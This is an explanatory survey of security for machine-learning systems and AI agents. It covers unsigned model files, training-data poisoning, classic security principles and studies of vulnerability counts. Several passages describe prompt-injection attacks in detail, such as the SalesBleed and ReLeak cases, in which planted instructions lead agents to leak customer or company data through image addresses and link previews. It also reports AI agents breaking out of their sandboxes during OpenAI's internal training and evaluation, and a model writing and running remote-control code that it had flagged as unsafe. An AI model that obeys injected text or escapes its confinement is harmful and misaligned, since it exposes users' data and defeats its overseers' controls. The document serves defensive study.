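Publishers also sometimes sign only a language model's weights and not the templates and configuration files that come with it, which also affect how it behaves. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these unsigned files. Signing and checking the whole package prevents it.

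A publisher's signature on a model doesn't cover versions that other people have converted. To run a large language model on an ordinary computer, for example, people often download a quantised version, in which someone has rounded the weights to save memory. In principle, a user could check such a file by repeating the conversion and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of these files and found that none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, partly because the file format has no place for some of it. In a trial on four repositories, they worked out the missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files exactly, so better records would solve much of this problem.

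Verifying that a model is an exact copy of what its publisher released doesn't show whether it was poisoned during training. If a publisher unknowingly trains a model on 250 malicious web pages and then signs it, the signature will be valid, and a scanner that looks for code will find nothing. A provenance record might list the web collection that contained the pages, but it wouldn't show that they were malicious. If someone later discovers the pages, developers can use the record to find out which models were trained on that collection and which products use those models.

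## Which lessons of conventional software security carry over?

Signing carries over from ordinary software to models almost unchanged, but it doesn't detect backdoors. Other established practices also work for some parts of a learned component and fail for others, so it helps to test each practice separately.

The usual starting point is a list of eight design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975, when many people often shared one large computer. They added two principles from physical security, work factor and compromise recording, which they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) applies all ten to machine learning, and the table gives one of its suggestions for each.

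| Principle | Meaning | Suggestion for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep protection small and simple | Prefer a simple, careful defence to an elaborate one |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule grants it | Withhold predictions when the model isn't confident |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to everything | Control who can query the model, and check where its data came from |
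| Open design | Don't depend on a secret design | Assume that attackers will obtain or copy the model |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys instead of one | Train several models on separately collected data |
| Least privilege | Give each part only the access it needs | Remove access to the training data after training |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little as possible between users | Send untrusted queries to a sturdier, more expensive model |
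| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy to use correctly | Explain why the model refused an input |
| Work factor | Compare the cost of an attack with the attacker's resources | Don't rely on puzzles that attackers can cheaply pay people to solve |
| Compromise recording | Keep reliable records of break-ins | Log queries and look for signs of an attack |

Ordinary software doesn't follow all of these eight security principles either. Smith (2012) found that least privilege, open design, fail-safe defaults, separation of privilege and least common mechanism were thriving, but the other three were not. Companies sold new versions by adding features, which made their products more complicated. Networks divided security decisions among firewalls, spam filters and antivirus programs, so no single point could check everything. Users put up with passwords but hardly found them acceptable.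 When a product containing a model breaks one of these three principles, the model may not be the cause.

### Limits on access

Least privilege carries over unchanged, because it restricts what a component can reach and doesn't depend on how the component works. An operating system can block a language model's access to payroll files as easily as any other program's.

But access to training data is a special case, because the trained model still contains traces of the data. McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) point this out in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, and agree with Papernot that a system should lose access to the data once training ends.

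Differential privacy limits how much those traces can reveal about any one person. Let M be the training procedure, d and d′ two datasets that differ in a single record, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S].

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, one patient's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. This limit holds whatever the attacker knows or tries, a worst-case guarantee that a test score can't give.

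Papernot describes PATE, a method that divides the sensitive records among many models and takes a vote among them. Each record trains only one model, so it can change at most one vote. Accuracy and privacy both improved when the developers released an answer only if nearly all the models agreed.

Withholding an answer unless there is strong agreement is also a fail-safe default, which many classifiers lack. Papernot gives the example of an insurer's model that sorts applicants into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. If it receives the records of someone who is only nearsighted, it still has to choose one of the three. The developers could add a "no answer" result for when the model's confidence is low, but attackers can often manipulate a neural network's confidence. McGraw and colleagues add that showing confidence scores to strangers helps them construct adversarial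 inputs.

Safe defaults are more dependable in the code around the model than in the model itself. An agent's software can refuse every tool call that no rule allows, however confident the model is. Complete mediation means checking every call, whatever route it takes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how Claude Code once fell short of this by letting "ping" run without approval, though it asked before running many other commands that could send data to unknown places. Ping checks whether another computer responds, but first looks up that computer's name, which can send a request to a server the attacker controls. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read a secret key and send it to the attacker as part of the name.

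The principle applies unchanged to agents. The hard part is finding every route by which data can leave, a problem programmers had before agents.

### Published weights and unreadable models

Open design is hard to carry over to learned components. It works well for encryption because the method is separate from the key. Anyone can study AES, the US government's encryption standard, and its users are still safe as long as their keys stay secret. If a key leaks, its owner can replace it.

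A model has no equivalent of a cryptographic key, which can be replaced if it leaks. The parameters that make the model work also help an attacker, and replacing them means training another model, which may well make many of the same mistakes.

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate in one step how a small change to each value in a picture would affect the prediction. An attacker who can only submit pictures could change the values one at a time, but a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values. Better methods need fewer queries. Papernot also points out that attackers can train a substitute on the hidden model's answers and attack the substitute instead, since different models tend to share many errors. Keeping weights secret therefore makes an attack harder, but it is a poor basis for a product's security.

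Economy of mechanism does not carry over to the model itself. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to be simple because a mistake that lets in an attacker may never show up in normal use, so somebody has to find it by inspecting the design line by line. Nobody can inspect billions of parameters this way. McGraw and colleagues write that machine learning "seems to defy" the advice to keep things simple.

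The code that checks the model's actions can still be simple. If a hundred-line program decides which files an agent may open, a reviewer can read it in an afternoon. This is a good reason to put the important checks in that code.

### Inside products with millions of users

Papernot's analysis was largely theoretical. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues examined how well standard security practices worked for deployed Microsoft machine-learning systems with millions of users. They had full access to these systems.

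Many of the vulnerabilities found in software with learned components were in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Suppose one model checks that a camera is pointing at a real face and another identifies the person. If the program passes on pictures that the first model should have stopped, the second receives inputs it was never meant to handle. Making either model more accurate on normal pictures doesn't fix the code that connects them.

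Rejecting or cleaning up invalid inputs worked poorly, and the checks were less robust than the models they were supposed to protect. A driving system should ignore a picture of a stop sign on an advert, but image training sets didn't label printed signs differently from real ones. The standard dataset for detecting fake recordings had 18,000 utterances, while one for recognising speech had over 65,000.

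Independent testing was difficult too. Designers preferred to keep their systems secret, because publishing a model's weights makes stronger attacks possible. Private testers had access, but they couldn't separately test anything smaller than a whole model. In ordinary code, testers can measure how many lines their tests have run. But almost any input runs every line of a neural network's code, so the line count is a poor measure of how thoroughly they have tested the model.

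Evtimov and colleagues report that attackers seldom succeeded on their first try, even when they knew every detail of the system. Attacks on video fooled the model in some frames but not others. They therefore recommend making attacks take more effort, for example by cutting off anyone who submits several suspicious inputs. As with blocking known prompt injections, this does little against an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the system.

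One proposal is a shared record of model failures, like the CVE list of known software vulnerabilities. Developers could add the recorded examples to their own training data. Users can normally learn from a CVE entry which version of a program to replace, but a class of pictures that fools object detectors may affect many unrelated products, and there may be no fixed version to install.

The paper names no products and doesn't count the flaws, so it can't show how common they were. It also predates today's agents, but its account of how a product can fail at the connections between its models is still useful because agents pass even more data between components.

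### Why models are hard to patch

Fixing a faulty line of code leaves most of the program unchanged, but retraining a model can change its answer to any input. Even if the retrained model is more accurate overall, it can cause a regression, which is when an update breaks something that used to work.

Suppose an image site removes any picture with a violence score above 0.9. A new version of the classifier ranks pictures better but gives them all slightly lower scores. If nobody changes the threshold, the site will start letting through violent pictures it used to catch.

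Evtimov and colleagues saw programs that depended on a particular model's outputs. Some expected the outputs to follow a certain distribution. Others used stored outputs from an old model, so engineers had to run the old and new versions side by side until the new one had processed enough data. The engineers couldn't release urgent fixes, and models with known weaknesses often stayed in use for a long time.

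One remedy has been to leave the main model alone and put separate defences in front of it, because they are quicker to replace than the model. This is sensible as a temporary measure. But if each new defence blocks only the latest attack, developers will repeat a mistake the software industry made in the 1990s.

McGraw and colleagues describe how companies once waited for someone to break a program, fixed the flaw, and waited for the next one, a practice that became known as "penetrate and patch". Around 2000, more companies concluded that they had to design security into software from the start.

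Microsoft is the best-known example of a company that made security analysis part of software development. Its *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) describes a memo in which Bill Gates asked staff to make the company's products as dependable and secure as electricity or the telephone. According to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, the company first applied this goal to Windows Server 2003 and launched its Security Development Lifecycle in July 2004. The lifecycle added security work to each stage of development, such as threat models during design and tools to scan the code. A team independent of the developers also had to review each product before release, according to the company's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2004).

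Microsoft issued 40 "critical" or "important" security bulletins for Windows 2000 Server in its first 320 days on the market, and 9 for Windows Server 2003 in its first 320 days. The drop came from the earlier security work, before the full lifecycle existed. The comparison is uncontrolled, though, because the products differed, outsiders may have searched one harder than the other for flaws, and Microsoft began grouping updates into monthly releases in 2003, which could have affected the number of bulletins.

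Design review probably matters more for models because they are hard to patch. It also transfers easily, since before training anything, a team can ask where the training data will come from and what a prediction will trigger. McGraw and colleagues reviewed the design of a generic system with nine parts, from the raw data to the outputs, and listed 78 risks. Code scanners transfer less well, because they don't cover learned behaviour.

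### Agents as operating systems

An operating system runs programs that may be faulty or hostile. Its core, the kernel, controls access to files, memory and the network, so a program can open a file only if the kernel allows it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating a language model in the same way. It compares the model to a user whom anyone might trick, and the software that runs the model (the runtime) to the kernel. Tools correspond to the requests programs make to the kernel, and the model's context corresponds to memory.

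One study tested four open-source agents that people run on their own computers. The best known is OpenClaw. IronClaw is a version built for security, Nanobot has a deliberately small code base, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted environment. The study used 16 attacks, some carried out by sending the agent messages and others by installing a malicious skill. An attack counted as a success if it worked in at least one of three tries.

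| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |

None of the four agents kept different users' data properly apart, and all of them revealed one user's secrets to another user who asked. They also all sent messages to strangers on an attacker's behalf. Sandboxing, which confines a program to a limited part of the computer, prevented most attacks on system files and passwords, but OpenClaw's default settings didn't include it.

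Nanobot, whose core has fewer than 6,000 lines of code, did as well as the security-focused IronClaw. This is mildly encouraging for economy of mechanism, but the researchers had switched on Nanobot's optional sandbox, so its small size can't fully explain the result.

Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model has little effect on many of the attacks, but their results are more mixed. Their main tests used an open-weight Qwen model. When they ran OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks worked, though they hadn't adapted the attacks to the new model. For IronClaw, the number of successful attacks fell only from 7 to 6, after they had adapted some of them. A model that refuses harmful requests clearly helps when the runtime enforces very little, but it isn't a substitute for keeping users' data apart.

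### Where the comparison fails

A phone app has a fairly fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's purpose changes with each request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on one issue in a software project. The agent needs to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary, the agent only needs to read. These permissions have to be inferred from ordinary sentences, possibly after the agent has read hostile text. If another language model infers them, an attacker may be able to fool that model as well.

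Operating systems also have clear places to check a request. A browser agent may produce only clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks is nearly useless when the same click can save a document on one page and delete it on another. One solution is to check the resulting web requests, which show more clearly what the agent is about to do.

Information-flow control works like taint analysis but with more labels, such as "private" or "from a stranger", and rules about where labelled data can go. It has the same trouble with a model, because any input may affect the output. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, the safe assumption is

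labels(output) = labels(x₁) ∪ labels(x₂) ∪ … ∪ labels(xₙ).

If an agent reads 20 emails and one is from a stranger, everything it writes afterwards carries the "from a stranger" label. A strict rule would then stop it from replying to anyone. Developers can allow exceptions, but someone has to decide which ones are safe.

Agents also need to follow some instructions they find while working, such as those in a tool's manual. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to a web page loading new code. Browsers usually know which address the code came from and can confine it, but agents can't reliably trace or confine the instructions they find.

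A more basic objection is that a capable enough model might break out of any restrictions. OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs during internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards switched off and no outside attacker directing them. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents were in separate sandboxes but shared a service for downloading software packages. They used it to communicate with each other and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

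The paper attributes this to incomplete enforcement of known principles. One principle on the 1975 list, "least common mechanism", is to limit shared services because they can become hidden paths between users. Incomplete enforcement explains how the agents got out, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because people have followed these principles imperfectly for 50 years and a model that searches hard for mistakes makes each one more dangerous.

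### Neglected practice or a new problem?

There is a strong case that much of the trouble comes from neglecting old lessons. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) urges developers to apply the 1975 list directly to agents. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, bases its advice on least privilege, complete mediation and defence in depth (several layers of protection in case one fails). Pirch and colleagues argue that combining the protections already present in different agents would make them safer without new research.

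*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that all eleven real attacks it examined let information flow somewhere it shouldn't have. But naming the broken principle afterwards is easier than writing a rule that would have stopped the attack and still let the agent do its job. Christodorescu and colleagues, who studied the same eleven attacks, agree that established methods can stop many attacks but conclude that some raise new problems.

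Evtimov and colleagues caution against overstating the difference, since ordinary software also has unpredictable bugs and code that nobody fully understands. But security rules for learned components do seem to depend on meaning more often. A company can program its payment agent never to send more than £500 to a new supplier, and ordinary code can enforce this however badly the model behaves. Ordinary code can't enforce a rule against paying fraudulent invoices, because it would have to recognise fraud. The old methods can still limit the loss to £500 per new supplier, or require a second person to approve each payment, which is separation of privilege.

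The spending limit is also easier to improve than the model. If the company lowers it to £200, every payment the old limit blocked stays blocked, provided the code works. If the company retrains the model to spot more fraud, the new version may reject a fraudulent invoice that the old one approved, but approve another that the old one would have rejected.

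## How common are these flaws in released software?

An experiment can show that an attack works on one application, but not how many released applications have the same flaw. Researchers have tried to find out by testing batches of applications, reading vulnerability records and inspecting source code.

*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023) reports that 31 of the 36 applications tested were vulnerable to prompt injection. Newer models resist such attacks much better, so this figure is a poor guide to applications released today. The figure also excludes flaws in the code around the model, which later studies have counted.

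### What the advisories record

A security advisory is a published notice of a vulnerability in a named piece of software. It usually lists the affected versions, the severity, and one or more CWE labels that identify the type of flaw. GitHub, a site where developers share source code, keeps a large public database of advisories.

Shifat and colleagues searched this database for advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that contained words such as "llm", "openai" or "langchain". They found 295, affecting 133 packages. Of these packages, 84 were built around language models and accounted for 226 advisories. Another 16, with 34 advisories, were general tools that such software often uses. The remaining 35 advisories were for packages that had little or nothing to do with language models.

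These were the most common labels:

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Times recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection (two CWE entries) | Outside text becomes part of a system command | 41 |
| Code injection | Outside text runs as program code | 24 |
| Resource exhaustion (two CWE entries) | A request can use unlimited memory or other resources | 23 |
| Unsafe deserialisation | Loading stored data can run hidden code | 22 |
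| Cross-site scripting | An attacker's script runs in someone else's browser | 19 |
| Path traversal | A file name leads outside the permitted folder | 18 |
| Inefficient text patterns | A short input keeps a text search busy for a long time | 14 |
| SQL injection | Outside text becomes part of a database command | 11 |

An advisory can have several labels, so the combined rows may count some advisories twice. About two-thirds of the advisories were for flaws of high or critical severity, and about a fifth of the flaws had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

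These weaknesses are older than language models. The inefficient text patterns, for example, allow the same kind of attack that Crosby and Wallach described in 2003. Shifat and colleagues conclude that software built on language models mostly inherits familiar coding flaws, and found no evidence of a new class of flaw.

### The OWASP categories

A CWE label describes a mistake in the code, but not a model's role in it. To capture that role, Shifat and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of the 260 advisories for relevant packages and sorted them using the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks that security practitioners compile. Two of the researchers labelled each advisory independently, with substantial agreement, and then resolved their differences.

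They used the 2025 edition of the list. OWASP (2026) published a new edition in August 2026, which changed the rank of every category except the top two.

| Risk | Meaning | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Advisories, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input makes the model behave in unintended ways | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals private data | 2 | 2 | 17 |
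| Excessive agency | The model has too much freedom or access | 6 | 3 | 20 |
| Supply chain | A model, dataset, tool or library from elsewhere is unsafe | 3 | 4 | 44 |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with what the model learns or looks up | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Unbounded consumption | Requests can run up costs or overload the service | 10 | 6 | 17 |
| Misinformation | The model gives false but believable answers | 9 | 7 | 0 |
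| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | The model reveals its hidden instructions or other hidden material | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical indexes that models use to look up text | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Improper output handling | A program uses the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 | 12 |

The last column adds up to more than 100 because 37 advisories fitted more than one category. Of the 18 that involved prompt injection, 13 also involved excessive agency or improper output handling, so the injection usually caused harm through something the surrounding program allowed.

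The supply chain category, at 44%, overlapped most often with command injection, which is an ordinary flaw in a library that other developers build on. The figure is therefore not a count of tampered models and malicious packages. GitHub's advisories are mostly about packages that developers install, so a high share for supply chain was likely from the start. The sample is too small to show whether excessive agency, at 20%, is more common than prompt injection, at 18%.

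OWASP based earlier editions of its LLM Top 10 on practitioners' judgment alone. ReversingLabs reports that for the 2026 edition, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, then used software to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

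Prompt injection would have dropped out of OWASP's top ten LLM risks if the ranking had used incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that developers fight injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if the risk were smaller than practitioners think. Some injections may also go uncounted, because when an injected instruction makes a model write a harmful command, the record may mention only the command.

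Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents. A model can misinform people without any attacker, so a database of AI harms will contain many such cases. The incident ranking therefore includes more than security flaws.

### Are there really no new kinds of flaw?

CWE labels are weak evidence of how common these flaws are. Someone who reports an unfamiliar flaw has to choose a label from the catalogue and will probably pick the closest match. GitHub's advisories also have no field for recording that a language model was involved. For example, one advisory for spacy-llm, a library that adds language models to text-processing software, is correctly labelled as code injection, but the label doesn't show that an attacker could reach the flaw through prompt templates and text the model had written.

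Ma and colleagues tried to separate flaws that depend on a language model's behaviour from those that don't. They collected 2,888 vulnerabilities recorded for 230 open-source components taken from Huntr, a site that pays people to find flaws in AI software. Five researchers examined how an attacker would exploit each one. Only 41 required a language model to do something. Another 75 were in software that uses language models but didn't depend on the model's behaviour, such as a flaw that runs hidden code when someone loads a model file. They classed the other 2,772 as unrelated to language models. The 116 related flaws make up a dataset called LiLCVE.

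In 20 of the 41 cases, the program ran code or evaluated an expression that came from the model. In seven, it ran a database query from the model, and in another seven, the model chose a tool or its inputs. In the last seven, the program displayed the model's output or extracted structured data from it.

Most of these 41 flaws also have familiar labels, with four kinds of injection accounting for 65.9%. But they took more work to fix. Developers changed a median of 43 lines of code, compared with 14 for the 75 flaws that didn't depend on the model. Of the 41, 51.2% were rated critical, which isn't surprising because about half let an attacker run code, and Huntr's payments presumably encourage people to look for serious flaws.

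The claim that there is nothing new therefore seems right about the final coding mistake, but it doesn't cover how an attacker reaches that mistake through the model. It also barely addresses flaws in what a model has learned, such as an image classifier's failure on tilted photographs. Such a flaw may never get an advisory, however easy it is to exploit, because there may be no faulty line of code to report.

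### Why the shares differ so much

Ma and colleagues' 41 cases are only 1.4% of the vulnerabilities they collected. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which covered only agents, found a much higher share. Shen, Dai and colleagues collected 221 vulnerabilities in the 50 agent projects with the most GitHub stars (user bookmarks), drawing on the main public database, the projects' own advisories and their public discussion pages.

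In 62 of the 221, or 28%, the flaw was in how the application handled the model's output. In 52 of these, the application passed the output to a tool without proper filtering. Shen and colleagues also count flaws in how an application loads prompts and reference documents as agent-specific, which raises the share to 37.1%.

The 1.4% and 28% figures can both be right, partly because they cover different kinds of software. Huntr's list includes general machine-learning libraries, which may never act on a language model's output, whereas agents do so all the time. The share of flaws that involve the model also depends on how many ordinary flaws the software has. If an agent has ten flaws involving its model and ten in its web pages, the model accounts for half. If the developers fix all the web page flaws, the model's share rises to 100%, although the model is no more dangerous.

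Shen and colleagues also found problems with how flaws were recorded. Some had no CWE label, and at least one was mislabeled as "missing authorization" instead of code injection. Developers had fixed others after a public discussion but never published an advisory, so a study that relied on advisories would have missed them.

Projects also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. LlamaIndex, a popular framework for connecting language models to data, has a feature that turns questions into SQL. When someone reported that an attacker could use it to delete a table, a LlamaIndex developer replied that "SQL vulnerabilities are generally not eligible for bounty or CVE". On this view, developers who build the feature into their products are responsible for using it safely. This is defensible, but it means that a project's vulnerability count depends partly on its policy about which flaws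 qualify.

### Fixes that didn't work

Developers usually responded quickly to the 221 reports. They acted on 133 within 60 days, and the median time for the 159 they eventually acted on was 11 days. But they took no action on the other 62, and 43 of the 159 flaws they tried to fix were still exploitable afterwards. That left 105 flaws, or 47.5%, without an effective fix.

More than half of the 43 failed fixes were for flaws in which a model's output was passed to a tool. One example is PALChain, a part of LangChain that answers arithmetic and logic questions by having a model write Python code and running it. After researchers showed that it could run harmful commands, the developers blocked certain imports and functions. Researchers bypassed the block, then did so again after the developers extended it. LangChain eventually moved PALChain into a separate package for experimental code. This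 warned users but didn't fix the flaw.

The 47.5% figure covers popular open-source agents up to 2025, and developers may have fixed some of those flaws since. Flaws that an attacker can exploit only when the user has configured the software badly also count as fixed, and there were 12 of these. Some users will configure it badly, which would make the real situation slightly worse.

### Two commercial products

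Companies seldom publish their products' code, so outsiders know less about the flaws in it. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) of two proprietary agent products in 2025. The testers, from IBM Research, expected that stricter coding standards and formal reviews might have left fewer flaws, or at least subtler ones.

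One product was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub and suggests fixes. Anyone allowed to open a bug report could hide instructions in it, using formatting that hid them from people reading the page but not from the model. If a developer then asked the assistant to examine the report, the instructions could make it run commands on the company's server. The assistant could use only approved commands, but some of those can start other programs. From the server, the testers could reach stored copies of other projects' code.

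The other product let customers build their own agents. It ran their code in a container, which is supposed to isolate a program from the rest of the server. This container allowed unrestricted connections to the internet, held sensitive information about the company's internal systems, and kept data from earlier sessions. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control, the model identified it as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The testers could also run code through a debugging feature, without involving the model.

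Afterwards, the testers asked the developers what protection they had relied on. The bug assistant's developers said that users who tag a report for the assistant "are consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But those users couldn't see the hidden instructions. The developers had also trusted the company's existing cloud servers, which had safely hosted ordinary applications. Monitoring software on those servers didn't flag the attack because the commands came from a trusted internal service.

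Two products are far too few to estimate a rate, and the paper doesn't report how many other agents the team tested or whether any of them did well. The results do show that software built with a formal development process can still have these flaws.

### What developers test for

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) looked for tests and safeguards, rather than flaws, in 157 open-source agent projects that had at least 100 stars in May 2026.

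Of the projects, 137 (87.3%) had ordinary software tests, and 95 (60.5%) had tests related to security or safety, such as checking that an agent can't open a blocked website. Only eight (5.1%) had tests specifically for prompt injection or similar attacks. In 45 projects, the reviewers found a way for outside text, such as a web page or file, to influence a later action, and 44 of these had no tests for such attacks.

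Safeguards were more common than tests of whether they withstand hostile text. In 148 projects, a model could cause commands to run on the host computer. Of these, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation, and 103 had a sandbox or other isolation.

The 5.1% may be a little low, because another category, at 49.7%, combined ordinary performance benchmarks with some adversarial tests, and developers may keep other security tests private. The researchers used a language model to help find relevant material and then checked it by hand, but they didn't measure how often different reviewers agreed. They also recorded only whether a safeguard or test existed, not whether it worked. A project without an injection test may still be safe, but its developers have less evidence that it is.

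### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures whether software with a learned component has more flaws than similar software without one. Counting advisories can't answer this, because the count depends on how hard people look and how much they publish:

reported flaws = flaws present × share found × share of those published.

Suppose an agent has 20 flaws and a conventional program has 40. Bug bounties attract researchers to the agent, and they find and publish 30% of its flaws. Fewer people examine the conventional program, and they find and publish only 10% of its flaws. The agent then has six reported flaws and the conventional program has four, although the conventional program has twice as many flaws in total.

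A fairer study would give the same testers equal time with pairs of programs that do the same job, such as two shops' order-tracking pages, one with a chatbot and the other with a search form. The experiments on database indexes were similar in that learned indexes and B-trees holding the same data were both attacked, but they measured how much damage an attack did, not how often released products are vulnerable.

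The available counts also come almost entirely from software that uses language models, so they give no usable estimate of how often a released spam filter, image classifier or learned index has an exploitable weakness.

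## Have attackers exploited these weaknesses?

A flaw harms someone only if an attacker finds and uses it. It is hard to tell from news reports how often this happens, because they use "attack" for three different things. In a demonstration, researchers break into a product, usually through their own test accounts, and tell the company that makes it. In an attempt in the wild, someone outside research tries to steal data or cause damage, whether or not they succeed. In a harmful attack, the attempt succeeds and a victim loses something.

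Researchers at a security company built the attacks reported in Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), although its headline describes a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". Microsoft had fixed the flaws before the researchers published. Okemwa's *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (2026) also describes a flaw that researchers found.

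Incident databases also include flaws found by security researchers, and counting these entries as thefts gives too high a number. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes as "direct harm" some flaws that the security firm Capsule Security discovered in Microsoft and Salesforce products. The AI Incident Database includes a report, *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025), about a flaw that Microsoft fixed before it became public. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the same flaw, describes it as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but the people who broke the product worked for a security firm.

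### SalesBleed, from a web form to a customer list

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep records of customers and sales. Its Agentforce platform adds agents that work with these records. In September 2026, the security firm Zenity published a group of weaknesses in Agentforce under the name SalesBleed. Exploiting them required no password, and most of the software involved was working as its developers intended.

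A standard feature called Web-to-Lead lets a company put a form on its public website and saves whatever a visitor types to the CRM as a "lead", a record of a possible customer. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, explains that an attacker could type instructions into the form. They had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce to deal with the new lead and the agent read the attacker's text as part of its task. The record stayed in the CRM afterwards, so every later request about that lead could trigger the instructions again.

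In Zenity's test, the instructions told the agent to look up company names and deal sizes in other records. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the firm's warning that the instructions could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach. In a typical set-up, that includes accounts and contacts.

The agent then put the data into the address of an image and included the image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the data to the attacker. Salesforce's Trusted URLs filter was supposed to block links and images from unapproved sites, but it mishandled some domain endings and special characters. According to Antipov, Agentforce could tell the employee that it had blocked the content even though the browser had already sent the data.

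A second route used Slack, a workplace messaging service that automatically opens links to show a preview. Neither route required the employee to click anything, so researchers call such attacks "zero-click".

The remaining weakness let the agent reply in Slack discussions without asking the user or clearly showing who had started the message. An attacker could use this to send phishing messages that would appear to come from the company's own agent and try to trick people into giving away passwords or money.

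| Step | Assumption that failed | Salesforce's fix |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text becomes a lead | Records inside the CRM are safe for an agent to read | None described |
| The agent reads the lead | The agent will treat the text only as data | None described |
| The agent looks up other records | Access is harmless if the agent has permission | None described |
| The answer contains an outside address | The filter recognises every unapproved address | Corrected the filter |
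| A browser or Slack opens the address | Data can't leave until somebody clicks | Relied on the corrected filter |
| The agent posts in Slack | Readers can tell who is behind a message | Showed who started it, and required the user's approval |

三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, found no public evidence that anyone had used SalesBleed against a real company. Zenity reported the problems on 1 June. Salesforce corrected the filter on 18 August, 78 days later, and Zenity confirmed the last of the Slack fixes on 21 September.

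The filter had been part of the fix for an earlier attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes ForcedLeak, which another security firm, Noma Security, disclosed in September 2025. ForcedLeak also began with instructions in a Web-to-Lead form. Salesforce responded by enforcing Trusted URLs and regaining control of an expired domain that attackers could have used. A year later, Zenity used the same form and bypassed the filter.

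It makes sense for Salesforce to restrict where the agent can send data, since nobody knows how to make a model reliably ignore instructions in a record. But the filter has to recognise every unapproved address, however an attacker writes it. Limiting what the agent can look up would help even when the filter fails. An agent summarising one lead probably doesn't need to read every customer's account.

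### Does the same pattern recur?

In December 2026, Simonovich (2026) announced in *ReLeak* three ways to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, part of the security company Cato Networks. The attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, which the victim doesn't have to open. When the victim later asks Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot may retrieve the email and follow the instructions.

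*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes three ways the data got out. In one attack, Copilot put the data in an image address, and Microsoft's Bing search service fetched the image and passed the data on. In another, Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's own software followed the link while processing the file. The third attack used Copilot's ability to run Python code. The code was supposed to run without network access, but the researchers got around the restrictions and sent the data straight to an outside server.

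Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the Python route on 17 September and the other two in mid-November, at least 83 days after Cato reported them. Microsoft's protections against prompt injection had not stopped any of the three attacks. Cato knows of no case in which a criminal used any of these attacks.

Several other demonstrations follow much the same path:

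| Name | Who carried it out | How the attacker's text got in | How data could get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Aim Security | An email | An image address |
| ForcedLeak | Noma Security | A public web form | An address on an expired domain |
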